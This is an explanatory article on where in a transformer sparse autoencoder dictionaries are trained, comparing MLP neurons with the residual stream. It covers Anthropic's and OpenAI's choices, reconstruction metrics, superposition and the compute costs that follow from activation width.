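# Why sparse autoencoders for large language models moved from MLP neurons to the middle of the residual stream

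## Where in a transformer a dictionary can be trained

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one to try to learn what the larger one represents. Here the larger network is a language model, and its activations are the long lists of numbers it computes while predicting the next piece of a text. The autoencoder learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns from a large set, called its dictionary, and a person may be able to tell what a given pattern stands for.

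A language model computes many lists of numbers for the same token, so anyone training a dictionary has to choose among them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made two different choices. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the hidden neurons of a tiny one-layer model. Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. Following one token through one layer shows how the two places differ in the architecture.

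### One token, one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. It passes through 32 layers, or blocks (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), and each block adds to it twice.

Attention comes first. It combines information from the vectors of the current token and earlier tokens, weighted by relevance, into a new vector of 4,096 entries, which the block adds to the token's existing vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It widens the updated vector to 14,336 entries, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a final matrix, the down-projection, to return it to 4,096 entries. The block adds this output to the token's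 vector too. The 14,336 intermediate values are the neurons. Recent models such as Llama widen the vector with two matrices in parallel, apply the nonlinearity to one of the results, and multiply it by the other entry by entry. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) follows the usual convention of treating these products as the layer's neurons.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the accumulating vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Write a(i) for what attention adds in layer i, m(i) for what the MLP adds, and r(0) for the embedding. The stream after layer L is then

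r(L) = r(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

After layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, that makes a sum of 33 vectors, all of the same width.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on Columbia University's computer science site, points out that the terms in this formula depend on one another in nonlinear ways. Adding a vector v to the stream after layer 10 also changes every a and m between there and layer 20, so the stream after layer 20 does not simply shift by v.

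The residual stream also has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, with MLPs four times as wide as the stream, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and the later layers contain as many neurons again. They called activations like the stream's "bottleneck activations" and expected them to be "unusually challenging to interpret". This was a major reason they studied the weights linking pairs of layers instead of the stream itself. Anthropic nonetheless trained its 2024 dictionaries on the middle of the stream.

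### The sites and their widths

A site is a place in the model whose activations a dictionary learns to rebuild, and its width is the number of entries in the vector found there. One block of Llama 3.1 8B offers these:

| Site | What the vector holds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, a(i) | What attention adds to the stream | 4,096 |
| MLP neurons, h(i) | The hidden values inside the MLP, just before the down-projection | 14,336 |
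| MLP output, m(i) | What the MLP adds to the stream | 4,096 |
| Residual stream, r(i) | The running sum after the block | 4,096 |

The neurons are the odd one out, 3.5 times as wide as the rest. In Google's Gemma 2 2B the ratio is exactly four. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons over that model's 26 layers, or 9,216 per layer, against a stream of 2,304. (Anyone checking this against Google's own report, *Gemma 2* (2024), will find a "feedforward dim" of 18,432. That is twice the number of neurons, because it counts both widening matrices.)

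MLP neurons and MLP output are different sites, though people have treated them as the same. The output is the neuron activations multiplied by the down-projection, m(i) = W h(i), where W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. W sends at least 10,240 dimensions of neuron activity to zero, so the neurons can vary a good deal without affecting the rest of the model. A dictionary trained on the neurons has to account for that variation, which is absent from the output.

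An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special directions in the activation space, known as a "privileged basis". The coordinates of the MLP output and the residual stream have no such status, because one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning small sets of units that preserve a behaviour when all other units are fixed at their average values. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had treated the coordinates of the MLP output as the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the actual neurons, the circuits were about 100 times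 smaller and much of the autoencoders' advantage disappeared, so at least some of the neurons' poor reputation came from measuring the wrong units.

The term "attention output" has a milder version of the same problem, because it can refer to two different vectors. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the vector that attention adds to the stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the joined outputs of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) before the final matrix mixes them. In Gemma 2 2B, these joined outputs have 2,048 entries (8 heads × 256 entries each), while the stream has 2,304.

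### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Researchers train dictionaries on the working assumption that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

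In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were active rarely enough, it kept all five, but their representations overlapped.

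Superposition is worthwhile only if features are rarely on together in combinations that give wrong readouts. For example, five features can be assigned directions spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart, with each feature either on (1) or off (0). If only the first feature is on, a readout along its own direction gives 1, along its two neighbours 0.31, and along the two far directions −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each readout and applying a ReLU, which sets negatives to zero, leaves only the first feature, shrunk to 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are on together, each reads 0.19 and disappears after the same steps, while the feature between them, which is off, comes out at 0.31.

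It also gives one explanation of why single neurons are hard to interpret. Each neuron is one axis of its layer's activation space, and if the features do not line up with the axes, each neuron's activation mixes many features. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In the same model, the direction their autoencoder found for Arabic script had sizeable components on 27 of the 512 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

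Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that perpendicular features produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are tilted away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent. The average prediction loss is about 0.82 if the neuron fires for one feature and 0.69 if it fires for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

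How interpretable neurons look also depends on how strongly they activate. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the learned units of a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The two scored about equally well for interpretability on each unit's strongest activations, but the neurons scored noticeably worse over the whole range of activation.

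### The autoencoder

Let x be the activation vector at the chosen site, with n entries, and let F be the dictionary size, usually well above n. (Bricken and colleagues went as far as 131,072 on 512 neurons.) The encoder computes one number for each unit of the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), for i = 1 to F

Here wᵢ is a learned vector of n weights, the dot is the ordinary dot product, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

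x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … (up to unit F)

Each dᵢ is a learned direction with n entries, and c is one more learned offset, shared by all inputs. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The bars denote the length of a vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. Templeton and colleagues include the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate. To enforce sparsity in other ways, He and colleagues keep only the K largest activations, while Lieberum and colleagues give each unit a threshold and penalise the number of active units directly.

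Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units latents, to distinguish them from the features the model itself represents. Many papers, including Anthropic's, use "feature" for both, which implicitly assumes that the method has worked.

In a small example, n = 3, F = 4, each wᵢ equals dᵢ, every bᵢ is −0.1, c is zero, and the input is x = (1.9, 2.45, 1.1).

| Latent | Direction dᵢ | wᵢ · x + bᵢ | Activation fᵢ |
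|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.10 − 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.10 − 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.05 − 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −2.35 − 0.10 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and the reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4, 1.0). It differs from x by (0.1, 0.05, 0.1), a squared error of 0.0225. With λ = 0.01, the activity penalty is 0.04, so this input contributes 0.0625 to the loss. The choice of site affects the equations only through n and the contents of x.

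### Measuring a reconstruction

The simplest measure is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. L0 is 2 in the example and was below 300 for all three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. A low L0 doesn't by itself make a dictionary good, because a dictionary whose latents never activate has an L0 of zero. Researchers therefore report L0 alongside a measure of accuracy.

One such measure is variance explained, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65 percent. The result depends on the baseline. Lieberum and colleagues compare the dictionary with always guessing the average activation. This is a harder test than the one used by He and colleagues, who divide the squared error by the squared length of x, in effect comparing the dictionary with a guess of zero. Suppose the squared length averages 10, of which 6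 comes from an offset common to all tokens, and the squared error averages 2. The same dictionary then scores 80 percent against a guess of zero and 50 percent against the average.

Neither number measures whether the missing part affected the model's predictions. To test this, researchers replace x with x̂ at the site while running the model, compute the remaining layers from x̂, and record how much the prediction loss rises. Lieberum and colleagues use this rise, the delta loss, as their main measure of accuracy. They found it consistently higher for residual-stream dictionaries than for those on MLP or attention outputs, even though the share of variance left unexplained was similar. They conjecture that this is because the stream contains everything that later layers receive from earlier ones, whereas one MLP's output is a small part of that sum, so even a large error in it has a limited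 effect.

Some papers convert the rise into a fraction of loss recovered, among them Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*:

(loss with x set to zero − loss with x̂) / (loss with x set to zero − normal loss)

Measuring the share of loss a dictionary recovers, relative to zeroing the site, can reverse a comparison between sites. In an invented example, a model has a normal loss of 2.0. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 10.0, while substituting the dictionary's reconstruction gives 2.4. Zeroing one MLP output raises the loss only to 2.5, and the reconstruction there gives 2.1. The residual-stream dictionary adds four times as much loss as the MLP dictionary (0.4 against 0.1), yet it recovers 95 percent of the loss and the MLP dictionary recovers only 80 percent.

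## What the laboratories said about their choice of site

Anthropic used MLP neurons in 2023 because of the model it wanted to understand. Elhage and colleagues had earlier analysed a one-layer, attention-only transformer without decomposing any of its hidden activations. Bricken and colleagues argued that once an MLP with a ReLU is added, understanding the model requires some way to decompose the MLP layer. They called this model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand" and its neuron values "the activations we can't avoid needing to decompose".

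Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the model's 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One of their tests for a good dictionary was whether it explained a significant part of what the MLP layer does, so they were trying to explain the layer itself. They mentioned in a footnote that the same method could decompose the residual stream, or the keys, queries and outputs of attention heads.

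Anthropic later gave three reasons for moving to the middle of the residual stream, and two of them could not have applied to the model it studied in 2023, which had only one MLP layer. That model could not spread a feature over several MLP layers, and it had no middle layer. The third reason, saving compute, could have applied in principle, but the largest dictionary had only about 134 million weights (2 × 512 × 131,072). The 2023 choice is therefore weak evidence of which site Anthropic would have preferred in a deep model.

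### Earlier dictionaries on the residual stream

Other researchers were already using the stream. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT, an early 12-layer language model from Google. Sparse coding is an older relative of the autoencoder, and it finds the active directions for each vector by solving an optimisation problem. The researchers chose the stream because it is a running sum, so they expected the vector at any layer to contain the contributions of all lower layers. For the same reason, they trained a single dictionary on the outputs of all 12 layers.

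This let them follow one direction through the model's layers. For a direction that responded to the word "left", the strongest activations at the input mixed several senses of the word, but by layer 4 they were all on the verb, as in "she left early". There, a simple classifier using only this direction's activation separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

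Another direction came to represent measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples fitted that pattern at layer 4 or layer 6, but 64.5 percent did at layer 8 and 95.5 percent at layer 10. Yun and colleagues also found that a direction's strength changes smoothly from layer to layer, which fits the idea of a running sum. But it is doubtful that a direction whose strongest examples change this much represents the same feature at every layer.

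Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had a more practical reason for choosing the residual stream. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), came out a few weeks before Anthropic's and dealt mainly with the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which are 512 and 1,024 entries wide. When they tried MLP neurons, many of the latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others were dead, meaning that they never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. That leaves fewer usable latents than neurons, which is too few to represent every feature if the layer holds more features than neurons. Only the early layers largely avoided this problem. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that their training methods were "best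 suited to the residual stream".

I would not conclude much about the sites from this, and neither did Cunningham and colleagues, who blamed their training pipeline. They trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, while Bricken and colleagues used at least 160 times as many and periodically reset dead latents. With that method, Bricken and colleagues judged the typical latent interpretable in a dictionary eight times the size of the MLP layer, though in a much simpler model. The residual stream also had problems. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 stream in Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are) rose from 25 to 40.

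By February 2024, Bloom had released sparse autoencoders for every layer of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, a widely studied model. He described their reconstruction as fairly good in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024).

### Anthropic's notes from January to April 2024

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) show roughly when the move from MLP neurons to the residual stream happened. They are informal monthly notes, which Anthropic's researchers ask readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

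In January Anthropic was still training sparse autoencoders on MLP activations, now in an eight-layer model. Its researchers mentioned dictionaries for models with billions of parameters but did not say which site they had used, so the switch to the residual stream may already have begun.

The same notes contain an argument against using the residual stream. Anthropic had trained a one-layer model to keep few neurons active at a time, hoping that each neuron would then have one meaning. One neuron still responded to three unrelated kinds of text, including "it's" and "many of". No other neuron distinguished the three, but the model could do so by combining this neuron's output with the rest of the residual stream. Anthropic called it "less natural" to analyse the stream, or make it sparse, instead, because the stream has no privileged basis. To understand MLP layers as components, it preferred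 superposition to be inside the MLP rather than shared between the MLP and the stream.

Anthropic added that the neuron might be an example of a wider problem, "cross-layer superposition". Four months later, it cited this problem as a reason for choosing the residual stream. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The January argument was mainly about building models with interpretable neurons, where a privileged basis matters a good deal, but a sparse autoencoder learns its own directions and doesn't need one.

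Anthropic's February notes still concern MLP neurons and show no sign of a move to the residual stream. Anthropic discussed why most latents in its very large dictionaries fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. It attributed this to the sparsity penalty, which shut latents down before they had learned a useful direction.

Anthropic first used the residual stream in March, in a short study of how an 18-layer model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study used a dictionary trained on the layer 9 residual stream, with about 256 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Its only explanation for the choice of site is a bracketed "as in Cunningham et al."

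The study shows one convenience of the residual stream, which is that researchers can multiply a latent's direction directly by the weights of later attention heads. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers looked for the latent at "Jordan" that did most to favour "basketball" over "golf", and found one that responds to basketball vocabulary. They multiplied its direction by those weights to see which heads would turn it into a prediction of "basketball". The top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. Latents trained on neurons allow the same calculation, but their directions have to go through the down-projection first.

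In April Anthropic studied how dictionary quality improves with computing power, using the stream after the third layer of a four-layer model. It developed its new training recipe on both sites, and published results for a few small models. These are the ones from a four-layer model, all at the same layer and with 131,072 latents:

| Site | Sparsity penalty λ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
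|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| MLP neurons | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| MLP neurons | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

At equal penalties the MLP dictionaries reconstruct better, but they use two to three times as many latents per token. When L0 is similar, the stream dictionaries do better. The one with 81.6 active latents beats the MLP dictionary with 69.9 on both measures, and the one with 33.2 beats the MLP dictionary with 26.5. Some of that advantage must come from the extra active latents. The shares of loss recovered are also hard to compare between sites, for the reason given earlier. Anthropic presented the numbers as a test of its recipe and warned that L0 is unstable. In some cases, training for twice as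 long with half as many latents had changed the error by less than 1 percent and L0 by 30 percent. I don't think the table clearly favours either site.

### The three reasons given in May 2024

Templeton and colleagues explained their choice for Claude 3 Sonnet in a few sentences:

- The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so dictionaries are cheaper to train and run.
- The stream "in theory" helps with cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute a feature jointly.
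- The middle layer is "likely to contain interesting, abstract features".

These reasons don't all favor the stream over the same alternatives. Saving compute is a reason to choose the stream over the MLP neurons, but not over the MLP output, which is exactly as wide as the stream. The MLP output was an alternative at the time, and Anthropic's notes for March and April describe other groups training dictionaries on it. Cross-layer superposition is the only one of these reasons that favors the stream over the MLP output, because the output holds one layer's contribution and the stream holds the sum across layers. The point about abstract features is a reason to choose the middle of the model, and would apply equally to MLP neurons there.

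Some of the reasons are also better supported than others. It follows from simple arithmetic that a dictionary takes less compute when the vector is narrower, although Templeton and colleagues give no figures for Sonnet, whose size Anthropic keeps secret. They state the cross-layer argument tentatively and concede later in the paper that it fails for features computed partly in later layers.

Anthropic cites three sources for choosing the middle layer, all about MLPs, the site it was leaving. In the January note on the eight-layer model, Anthropic had the impression that layers 4 to 6 held the most high-level features, but had not made a careful count. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that interpretable neurons in the middle layers of large models tend to respond to more abstract concepts. The third source is a video on the neurons of a 40-layer model, labelled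 "rough early thoughts". This evidence may well apply to the residual stream, since the MLPs write into it, but the stream at the middle layer also holds everything that the earlier layers wrote.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries there:

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
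| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A latent counts as "dead" here if it never activates over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones. In April, Anthropic had reported less than 1 percent dead latents with its new training method. Cunningham and colleagues' main complaint about MLP neurons was dead latents, and moving to the residual stream evidently did not eliminate them at this scale.

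The largest dictionary was also far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them. They thought finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. Their budget fell far short of that, which helps explain why saving computation came first among their reasons for choosing the site.

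### A comparison that Anthropic did not publish

Templeton and colleagues report no dictionary trained on Sonnet's MLP neurons or MLP outputs, so their paper cannot show that the stream was the better site. They do compare the latents with the raw neurons. Because all the preceding MLPs write into the stream, an autoencoder trained there might simply have rediscovered individual neurons. To check, they correlated a random subset of latents from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82 percent of these latents, the most closely matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, write explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and use them to predict activations on new text. On average, the latents were significantly more interpretable.

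The comparison with raw neurons is good evidence for using a dictionary, but it is not evidence about where to train one, because a dictionary trained on the MLP neurons might have improved on the raw neurons by just as much. Bricken and colleagues had found that kind of improvement in the one-layer model.

Anthropic did some internal testing. "Scaling Monosemanticity" credits Hoagy Cunningham, with help from Adly Templeton, with having "de-risked" dictionary learning on the residual stream, as opposed to MLP neurons, for Sonnet's architecture. Cunningham was the first author of the 2023 residual-stream paper and had since joined the project. "Scaling Monosemanticity" gives no results from this work. The word "de-risked" suggests that he checked whether the method would work on the residual stream, which would not require showing that it worked better there than on MLP neurons.

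### Reasons that stayed implicit

Cunningham and colleagues had found the residual stream easier to train on than MLP neurons, and Anthropic cited them when it first used the stream. The existence of a method that already worked there is not among the three official reasons, but it probably had some influence on the decision, though by April Anthropic's own training method worked on both sites.

Another possible motive is that the middle of the residual stream is useful for steering, though Templeton and colleagues never give this as a reason for the site. Much of their paper is about steering, in which they fix a latent at an unusual value and run the later layers on the altered stream. When they held the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Every later layer reads from the stream, so a single dictionary halfway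 through the model can influence all the computation that follows. Changing one MLP's neurons also affects the later layers, but a dictionary trained there covers only what that MLP contributes.

Anthropic's research aim had also changed. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wanted to explain an MLP layer, and in January 2024 Anthropic was still judging methods by whether they helped with "MLP layers as a component of the overall model". By May the question was whether dictionaries could find interpretable features in a commercial model at all, including features relevant to safety, such as deception or dangerous code. A single dictionary on the residual stream is an obvious starting point for such a survey. It is less suitable for working out how a particular layer computes something, and Templeton and colleagues still said that they would ideally use transcoders for the MLPs. This is my reading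 of the sequence of papers, none of which gives this explanation.

### OpenAI's choice for GPT-4

OpenAI also chose the residual stream at about the same time. In June 2024 it described a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Both laboratories wanted a layer rich in features, but OpenAI's was deeper by a third of the model's depth. Its researchers wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features, but not one so late that it had become specialised in predicting the next token. They used layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small for the same reason.

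## How activation width sets the cost of a dictionary

Templeton and colleagues gave three reasons for using the middle of the residual stream. The first, that a dictionary there takes less compute, is the easiest to check because it follows mostly from the width of the activations.

### Parameters and operations

The encoder of a dictionary with F latents, trained on activation vectors of width D, has one weight for each pairing of a latent with a vector entry. That is F × D weights, and the decoder has another F × D. The biases add only F + D, so the total is about 2FD parameters.

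Multiplying a vector by a matrix of this size takes FD multiplications and about as many additions, or 2FD operations. During training, a program that takes no advantage of sparsity performs up to six products of this size for each token:

1. computing the latents' activations from the input
2. rebuilding the input from those activations
3. working out how to change the decoder's weights
4. working out how each latent's activation affects the loss
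5. working out how to change the encoder's weights
6. working out how the encoder's input affects the loss

That makes 12FD operations per token. The last product is needed only if the autoencoder subtracts a learned offset from its input before encoding it. OpenAI's design does this, but Anthropic's 2024 design does not, so it needs only 10FD. The comparison between sites is the same with either count.

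As an illustration, suppose a model has a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 neurons in each MLP, and someone trains a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on one or the other. (The smallest Sonnet dictionary had this many latents, but Sonnet's real widths are secret.)

| | Residual stream | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Width D | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Parameters, 2FD | 8.6 billion | 34.4 billion |
| Training memory at 16 bytes per parameter | 137 GB | 550 GB |
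| Training operations per token, 12FD | 52 billion | 206 billion |
| Operations to encode one token, 2FD | 8.6 billion | 34.4 billion |

The 16 bytes cover four 32-bit numbers: the weight, its gradient, and two running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores for it. The last row matters for using the dictionary while the model runs. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to process a token. Encoding every token would increase that by about half for the residual stream, but would more than triple it for the MLP neurons.

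The two values in every row differ by a factor of 4 because both dictionaries have the same number of latents. Researchers often set F to a multiple of the width instead, so that F = eD. The dictionary then has 2eD² parameters and needs 12eD² operations per token, so a site four times as wide requires 16 times as many of each. At 256 latents per dimension, the neuron dictionary in the example would have 4.2 million latents and 137 billion parameters.

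The factor of 16 depends on this convention. For someone who wants a dictionary of a given size, 4 is the fairer figure, because a wider site doesn't require more latents. If the wider site does hold four times as many features, even 16 is too low, because larger dictionaries also need more training data. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, found that the number of training tokens needed to converge grew roughly as F^0.6 for GPT-2 small and F^0.65 for GPT-4. Four times the latents would therefore need 2.3 to 2.5 times the tokens, and 37 to 39 times the total compute. The paper measured these exponents on the residual stream, and the exponent for neurons could differ.

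### Gated MLPs and mixtures of experts

The ratio of 4 comes from the original transformer design, in which an MLP has two matrices and 4D neurons, and so 8D² weights. A gated MLP has three matrices, so keeping the same number of weights means reducing the neurons to 8/3 × D, or about 2.7 per stream dimension. A dictionary for the neurons then takes 2.7 times as much compute as one for the stream if the number of latents is fixed, and 7.1 times as much if the latents grow with the width. Some gated models don't make the full reduction. Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5 neurons per dimension, which gives ratios of 3.5 and 12.25, and Gemma 2 2B has four. Gating therefore weakens the compute argument for the stream somewhat, but a dictionary there still takes clearly less compute.

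The case for the residual stream is stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and route each token to a few of them. Suppose a layer has 128 experts with 2,048 neurons each, the router picks eight experts per token, and the stream is 4,096 wide. The layer then has 262,144 neurons, 64 times the width of the stream, and each token uses 16,384 of them. A single dictionary for all the neurons would need 64 times the parameters of a stream dictionary with the same number of latents. Skipping the idle experts could reduce the computation to four times that of the stream dictionary.

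One could also train a separate dictionary on each expert. Each dictionary's input would be half as wide as the stream, but there would be 128 dictionaries, and a feature that several experts compute might appear in more than one. The experts' combined output is as wide as the stream, as in an ordinary MLP.

### Cheaper arithmetic

Only a small fraction of the latents are active on any token, so most of the dense arithmetic is multiplication by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that skip the zeros. A program still has to compute every latent once to find the active ones, but it can do nearly all the remaining work on those alone. Only one of the six dense products remains, which reduces the arithmetic by up to a factor of 6. In the example above, training would take about 8.6 billion operations per token on the stream and 34.4 billion on the neurons, so the ratio is still 4.

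A narrower site doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the latents' values before the program selects the active ones. The program has to store one number per latent for every token in the batch, and that count doesn't depend on D. Gao and colleagues found that these numbers took up much of the memory. They used batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments, and with 16 million latents, a batch of that size produces over 2 trillion numbers.

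Both laboratories also suggested building the dictionary as a mixture of experts, with a router choosing a small part of it for each token. This would reduce the computation in the one remaining dense product, but again by about the same factor at every site.

Mendoza-Smith's expander autoencoder, a 2026 design, could change the ratio. Each latent's direction can use only d of the D entries in the activation vector, at positions fixed at random before training, so a decoder with F latents has dF learned values instead of DF. The encoder reuses the decoder's weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, whose stream has 2,048 dimensions, a version with d = 7 had 293 times fewer decoder values than a full dictionary and kept 84 percent of the full dictionary's loss recovery.

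If d could stay at 7 on a wider site, the dictionary's storage would no longer depend on width, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 1. But Mendoza-Smith tested only the residual stream, and neurons might well need a larger d. The main experiments were also small, with 200,000 training tokens from Pythia-70M, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a dictionary the size of Sonnet's.

### Storing and moving activations

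Researchers run the language model to produce activation vectors for training, then either store the vectors or use them immediately. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs. Eight billion vectors from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB at 32-bit precision (8 billion × 3,584 entries × 4 bytes). The model has four MLP neurons per residual stream dimension, so the same number of neuron vectors would take about 400 TiB.

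Gemma Scope calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Reading them from disk was a bottleneck because an autoencoder has so few layers that it processes data very quickly. Training one dictionary on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. Several training jobs for the same site in the model therefore shared one stream of data.

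Wider activations mean more data to read, but the disks don't necessarily have to deliver it faster. Each token takes up 4D bytes and requires 12FD operations, which is 3F operations per byte regardless of D. With the same F, training a neuron dictionary would therefore read data at the same rate, but for four times as long.

Generating activations takes about the same compute whichever site in a layer one records, since the model has to run up to that layer anyway. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the interpretability company collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. At this stage, recording the narrower residual stream instead of MLP neurons saves only storage and bandwidth.

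### A measured cost

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained 36 autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, two per layer on the residual stream and one per layer on the attention output. Each had 24,576 latents, 32 times the stream's 768 dimensions, and took 20 hours to train on 1 billion tokens using a single A100 GPU. That comes to 720 GPU-hours for all 36.

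The formula accounts for only part of this time. With these numbers, 12FD is 226 million operations per token, or 2.3 × 10¹⁷ for the whole run. An A100 can perform 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic should take a little over three hours. Running GPT-2 Small on the same tokens takes a similar amount of arithmetic or less. The GPU probably spent most of the 20 hours moving data and running operations that left it partly idle. At this scale, quadrupling the width would probably have less than quadrupled the training time. The formula should be more accurate for dictionaries with millions of latents, where large matrix products take up most of the training time.

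Evaluation can also take more compute than training. Shi and colleagues list an audit of dictionary benchmarks that used about 84 GPU-hours to train its dictionaries and 500 to 650 GPU-hours to evaluate them. Much of the compute in an evaluation goes to running the language model, which takes the same amount at every site.

### What the saving buys

Templeton and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of compute to train a dictionary. At a given activation width, the compute required is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. They used all training data only once, so more steps also meant more data. They trained dictionaries with many combinations of latents and steps. With the best combination for each compute budget, the loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. As compute increased,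 the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

In these terms, moving to a site a quarter as wide is like having four times the budget. Gao and colleagues published a formula that gives a rough idea of what this is worth. For GPT-4's residual stream, they fitted the reconstruction error as

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With a budget of one hundred-thousandth, the error is 0.237. Four times the budget brings it down to 0.221, and 16 times to 0.207. That is a modest gain, and Gao and colleagues caution that error is not a fair way to compare dictionaries of different sizes, since having more latents makes reconstruction easier anyway.

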